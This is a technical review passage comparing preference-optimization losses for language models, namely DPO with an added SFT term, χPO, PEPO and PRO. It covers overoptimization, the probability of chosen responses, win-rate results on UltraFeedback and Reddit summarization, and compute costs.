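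However, the SFT term does not guarantee a gain on tasks with checkable answers. The small model that Cho and colleagues trained did slightly worse on GSM8K with the term than without it. Their earlier fine-tuning on the chosen responses cannot fully explain this, since Pang and colleagues' model benefited from the combined loss even after such a stage. The remaining differences are that Cho and colleagues used a smaller model, a ready-made dataset of solutions and an SFT weight they had not tuned.

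The combined loss does not always beat DPO alone, even when the model writes its own training data. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) describes training a model on its own responses to make its answers more factual. Joint training scored 57.16 on a test of factual questions and SFT followed by DPO scored 54.74, but neither improved on plain DPO overall.

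Long mathematical solutions may respond to DPO differently from short factual answers because a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem often share most of their text. When DPO lowers the probability of the incorrect solution, it can easily lower the probability of the correct one too, as it did in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, and a single wrong step can then spoil the answer. On MATH, though, the probability of correct solutions rose slightly under DPO and the combined loss still gained 5.3 points, so preventing a drop in probability can't be the only reason the SFT term helps.

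## How well does it prevent overoptimization compared with other methods?

Liu and colleagues show that RPO slows the fall in the probability of chosen responses, which they attribute to overoptimization. But this probability only indirectly indicates the quality of the model's own answers. Two studies tracked judged quality through longer training for DPO and several rivals, but neither tested the combined loss. In a direct comparison on UltraFeedback, the combined loss scored lowest of three methods meant to prevent overoptimization, though its SFT weight had not been tuned.

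### When chosen responses become less likely

Liu and colleagues argue that a policy trained with DPO drifts toward responses that its implicit reward overrates. Chosen responses are usually not among these, so they become less likely even if people like them.

This may well be what happens, but the log-probability of chosen responses still isn't a good measure for comparing DPO with RPO, because the SFT loss raises it directly, whether or not the answers improve. The small model that Cho and colleagues trained for a hundred passes gave the chosen responses almost 100% probability, yet answered a simple equation with meaningless fractions.

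The probability of the chosen responses can also fall while a model improves. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model in rounds of 20,000 pairs. The model wrote both responses in each pair, and a reward model ranked them. The training loss, α-DPO, is DPO with a slightly larger target margin on pairs where the reference policy already favors the chosen response. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, yet the model's scores on chat benchmarks rose.

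Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a reason to expect this. Suppose the reference policy has already learned to imitate the preferred responses, so that they resemble its own samples. Then

average of log(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The right-hand side is zero when training starts and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes, whether the change is good or bad.

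The toy problem shows that the same thing can happen when the chosen responses are better than average. When labelers compare pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, response a is the winner in 52% of pairs, b in 41% and c in 7%. Replacing the reference policy with the optimal policy for the true reward, with β at 0.5, raises the average true reward from 0.68 to 0.85 but lowers the average log-probability of these winners by 0.08. Response a becomes more likely, but the drops in log-probability for b and c outweigh its gain.

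This argument applies less well to Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their Mistral reference model was trained on UltraChat, while the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from other models. The policy could have improved while making those responses more likely, so a steady decline in their likelihood is more worrying there than in a model trained on its own answers.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted judged quality against the decline in the preferred responses' probability. Quality rose as these responses became less likely, then fell once the decline passed a certain point. A developer therefore can't tell from a drop in probability alone whether the model is past its peak quality.

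Shen and colleagues also tested the SFT term, with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the loss per token. It made only a marginal difference to DPO's performance, but when added to α-DPO it slowed the decline in probability and clearly improved performance for answers of a given length.

One reason for the small effect on DPO may be that a model has little to learn from imitating its own responses. A smaller Mistral model gave the chosen responses a typical probability of 76% per token when it had written them and 32% when they came from UltraFeedback.

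### Following quality through training

A more direct test is to judge a model's answers at several points in training, or at several KL distances from the reference policy, and see whether quality peaks and then declines. Rafailov and colleagues did this for DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops penalizing a pair once its margin is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

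All three losses produced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found with separate reward models. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none with IPO.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results well:

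quality = d · (p − q log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constants p and q depend on the model and the data. Quality peaks at d = exp(p/q − 1), and moving further from the reference policy reduces it. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than for this formula.

These results make the first RPO experiments harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model for one pass and the Gemma model for two, and compared only the final models. If DPO peaked early in the first pass, RPO could have finished ahead because it declined more slowly, peaked higher, or both. Distinguishing these explanations would require judging answers from intermediate checkpoints.

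Loss and ranking accuracy are easier to measure than the win rate, but they are poor substitutes for it. In the Reddit experiments, the win rate had little relation to either the DPO loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. Barla and colleagues found that DPO checkpoints with a *higher* loss on held-out pairs tended to have better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse model. Liu and colleagues chose their SFT weight by held-out loss, so another weight might have produced better answers.

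Judged quality is also an imperfect measure, because judges tend to favor long answers. When Shen and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's responses with ones the model had written, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 8.8 points, from 16.4% to 25.2%. But its average answer also grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and the length-corrected gain was only 2.9 points. A win rate can therefore rise mainly because the model is learning to write longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, but quality still peaked and then fell.

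### χPO with more training and a smaller β

Huang and colleagues tested whether χPO's stronger penalty on rare responses makes training more stable. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization task and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
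|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally after one pass at β = 0.05, which Huang and colleagues consider a standard setup for DPO. The difference appears with longer training or a smaller β. After four passes at β = 0.005, DPO's win rate is close to zero, while χPO's is still about 50%. χPO's win rate can also fall, dropping eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

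The same β constrains the two methods to different degrees. χPO adds a second penalty with the same weight, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy, so the rows for β = 0.005 compare a tightly constrained policy with a loosely constrained one. It would be fairer to compare the methods at equal KL distance or at each method's best β. With each method at its best β, χPO leads by 0.7 points in this table, which is well within the error. Still, for a developer who lacks the resources to search for the right β and stopping point, a method that is less sensitive to bad choices is valuable even if its best result is no better.

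Huang and colleagues compared χPO only with DPO. They give a theoretical example in which the combined loss fails, but we can't infer from it how that loss would have done in this experiment. An SFT term might have prevented some of DPO's collapse at β = 0.005, since it would have kept pulling the policy toward the summaries in the data.

### The comparison on UltraFeedback

Barla and colleagues tested the combined loss, along with χPO and their own method, PEPO, which makes a response likely only if several separately trained policies agree on it. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often each model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts beat those of the same model before preference training. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters judged the answers. The table gives each method's win rate in percent at its best epoch, the full pass through the data after which the win rate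 was highest.

| | Llama, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO plus SFT | 69.7 ± 1.6 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |
| χPO | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 82.8 ± 1.3 |
| PEPO | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 87.2 ± 1.2 |

On the Llama model, the combined loss and χPO score too close to tell apart, and PEPO leads both by more than five points. On the Mistral model, the combined loss is about ten points behind χPO and fifteen behind PEPO. The standard errors include variation between prompts but not between training runs, since every run used the same random seed.

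The tuning favored PEPO. Barla and colleagues tried two, three and four policies and several values of PEPO's other setting, but they list only one configuration for each of the two rival methods. For DPO plus SFT, the SFT weight was 0.005, as in Liu and colleagues' chat experiments, but β was 0.1, while those experiments seem to have used 0.01. If the SFT loss was summed over tokens, its weight was a tenth of DPO's starting weight of 0.05. If it was averaged, the weight on a 300-token response was about 0.00002, which made the method nearly plain DPO.

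Their SFT term imitated both the chosen and the rejected responses, as an estimate of the distribution that produced the data. The derivation allows this baseline, and in the toy problem it would still lower the probability of c, which appears in no comparison. But it loses the benefit of training only on the better answers, which probably accounts for much of the gain in the math experiments of Pang and colleagues. It also works against the preference loss. With a summed loss and a weight of 0.005 on each response, the SFT term starts to raise the probability of a rejected response once the pair's margin exceeds 2.9. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well a tuned SFT term on chosen responses alone would work.

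Reporting only the best epoch can also hide overoptimization. A method that peaks at 76% and then drops to 50% would beat one that reaches 70% and stays there. Barla and colleagues themselves argue that developers can't rely on stopping at the best moment, because they can't monitor answer quality during training.

They also plotted win rates after every pass for DPO and PEPO. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped significantly on every base model, while PEPO's rose and leveled off once it had enough policies. They published no such curve for the combined loss, so their results show how high its win rate got but not whether it later declined.

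Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead to pessimism that works without knowledge of π_data. Combining several models might help simply because their separate errors partly cancel. A variant of PEPO gives some support to this explanation. It replaces the minimum of the policies' probabilities with their average minus η times their standard deviation, where η is a tunable weight unrelated to the one in RPO.

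Suppose two policies give an answer probabilities of 50% and 10%. In theory, η should be 1, which gives 10%, the lower of the two. In practice, Barla and colleagues found that a value such as 0.1 worked better, which gives 28%, close to the plain average of 30%. This barely pessimistic variant had the highest win rate among the generation methods they compared on the Llama model. A plain average of the same policies would have been a useful control.

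### A small test with a known data source

Barla and colleagues expected the gap between the methods to narrow when the reference policy generates the data, because this restores the conditions that the other methods' guarantees require. They tested this on a simulated problem with no prompts and three responses. The second response has an average reward of 1.5, and the other two each have an average reward of 1. The data distribution gives the second response 93% probability.

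When the reference policy was the same as the data distribution, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the reference policy instead gave 99.95% probability to one of the inferior responses and 0.025% to the best one, PEPO with β at 0.001 still found the best response, but DPO and χPO did not.

χPO's failure has little to do with estimating rewards. Even if it knew that the best response was better by exactly 0.5, its formula would give that response only about 12% probability, because the penalty makes it so expensive to move away from this reference policy. The same reward gap under a KL penalty would give it practically all the probability. A β ten times smaller would remove χPO's limit but also weaken its protection against reward errors.

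The results in this test cover only DPO, χPO and PEPO, so they don't confirm the prediction for the combined loss. The combined loss ought to do well here, because the best response makes up 93% of the data. A policy that imitated the data would choose that response 93% of the time, however bad the reference policy was, and imitating only the chosen responses should do slightly better.

### Treating uncompared responses as neutral

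*Proximalized Preference Optimization*, or PRO, deals with uncompared responses without an SFT loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start by splitting the DPO loss in two. For a pair in which people prefer a to b with probability p, and the policy's margin is m, the expected loss is

log 2 + KL(½ ‖ σ(m)) − (p − ½) · m.

The KL term measures the divergence between a fair coin flip and one that lands heads with probability σ(m). It is smallest when the margin m is zero, so it keeps the policy close to the reference. The last term favors a wider margin in the direction people prefer.

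Only the last term depends on the labels, so one could calculate the KL term for any two responses, including pairs that nobody has compared. DPO calculates it only for the labeled pairs, and Guo and colleagues identify this simplification as the reason its loss leaves the probability of other responses undetermined. If the KL term covers all pairs, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is the same for every response outside the data, higher for preferred responses, and lower for dispreferred ones.

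Summing over all possible texts is impossible, so PRO merges the uncompared responses into one. The merged response's probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses, which training already computes. In the toy problem, the merged response is c. With β at 0.5, pairs weighted by the reference policy, and a weight of 2 on the KL term, the single comparison of a and b gives probabilities of about 87% for a, 7% for b and 6% for c. The combined loss would give c zero probability.

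PRO is therefore neutral about c, whereas RPO is pessimistic. PRO lets the preferred answer take some of c's probability but doesn't treat c as bad merely because nobody compared it. Neutrality is reasonable if the reference policy already writes mostly good answers, but pessimism is safer if most of the uncompared answers the model might give are poor. The weight on the KL term also has to be large enough, because at a weight of 1 this example has no solution with finite rewards.

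The merged response behaves differently for long texts. Shen and colleagues measured an average log-probability of about −360 for the chosen responses in UltraFeedback under a Mistral model. The labeled responses therefore have almost no probability in total, and the merged response has nearly 100% both before and after training, so its implicit reward is almost exactly zero. In effect, PRO compares each labeled response with a fixed reward of zero, which prevents the chosen and rejected responses from both becoming less likely without limit.

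Guo and colleagues report that PRO performs as well as or better than DPO and several methods designed for other kinds of feedback. PRO can also learn from single responses that people marked as good or bad, and it did about as well with one good response for every hundred bad ones as with equal numbers. Guo and colleagues object to adding a supervised loss to DPO because it may compromise the original aim of learning preferences. In the toy problem with noisy labels, the supervised loss compromised that aim only mildly.

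### What the methods cost

The combined loss, χPO and PRO each produce a single model that generates text at the usual speed. They mostly reuse probabilities that DPO already computes, so they add little or no computation to each training step. PRO would take far longer without the merged response, because it would have to sample extra responses, which Guo and colleagues estimate takes 10 to 100 times as long as training.

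PEPO also takes little compute to train. Each policy adds only 0.5% to 1.5% to the shared model's parameter count. Barla and colleagues cut the time per pass from 3.61 hours to 0.90 by training four policies on four GPUs. They therefore describe DPO as slower to train, but the total GPU time is the same, and developers could also spread DPO over four GPUs.

PEPO's extra computation comes when it generates answers. Taking the minimum for each token requires running every policy at every step, so three policies need about three times the computation of one. On an A100 GPU, this version took about 1.25 hours to generate and judge the answers to the 805 prompts. The exact method, which draws whole responses and rejects most of them, took about 80 hours. Its acceptance rate fell toward zero as training went on, and it often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. The variant based on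 the average and standard deviation needed about 1.2 attempts per answer and took around 4 hours.

The main work in using the combined loss is finding a good SFT weight. Each candidate requires another training run, and someone also has to generate and judge answers from each model because held-out loss is an unreliable guide. Testing three weights at four checkpoints each would mean judging twelve sets of answers.
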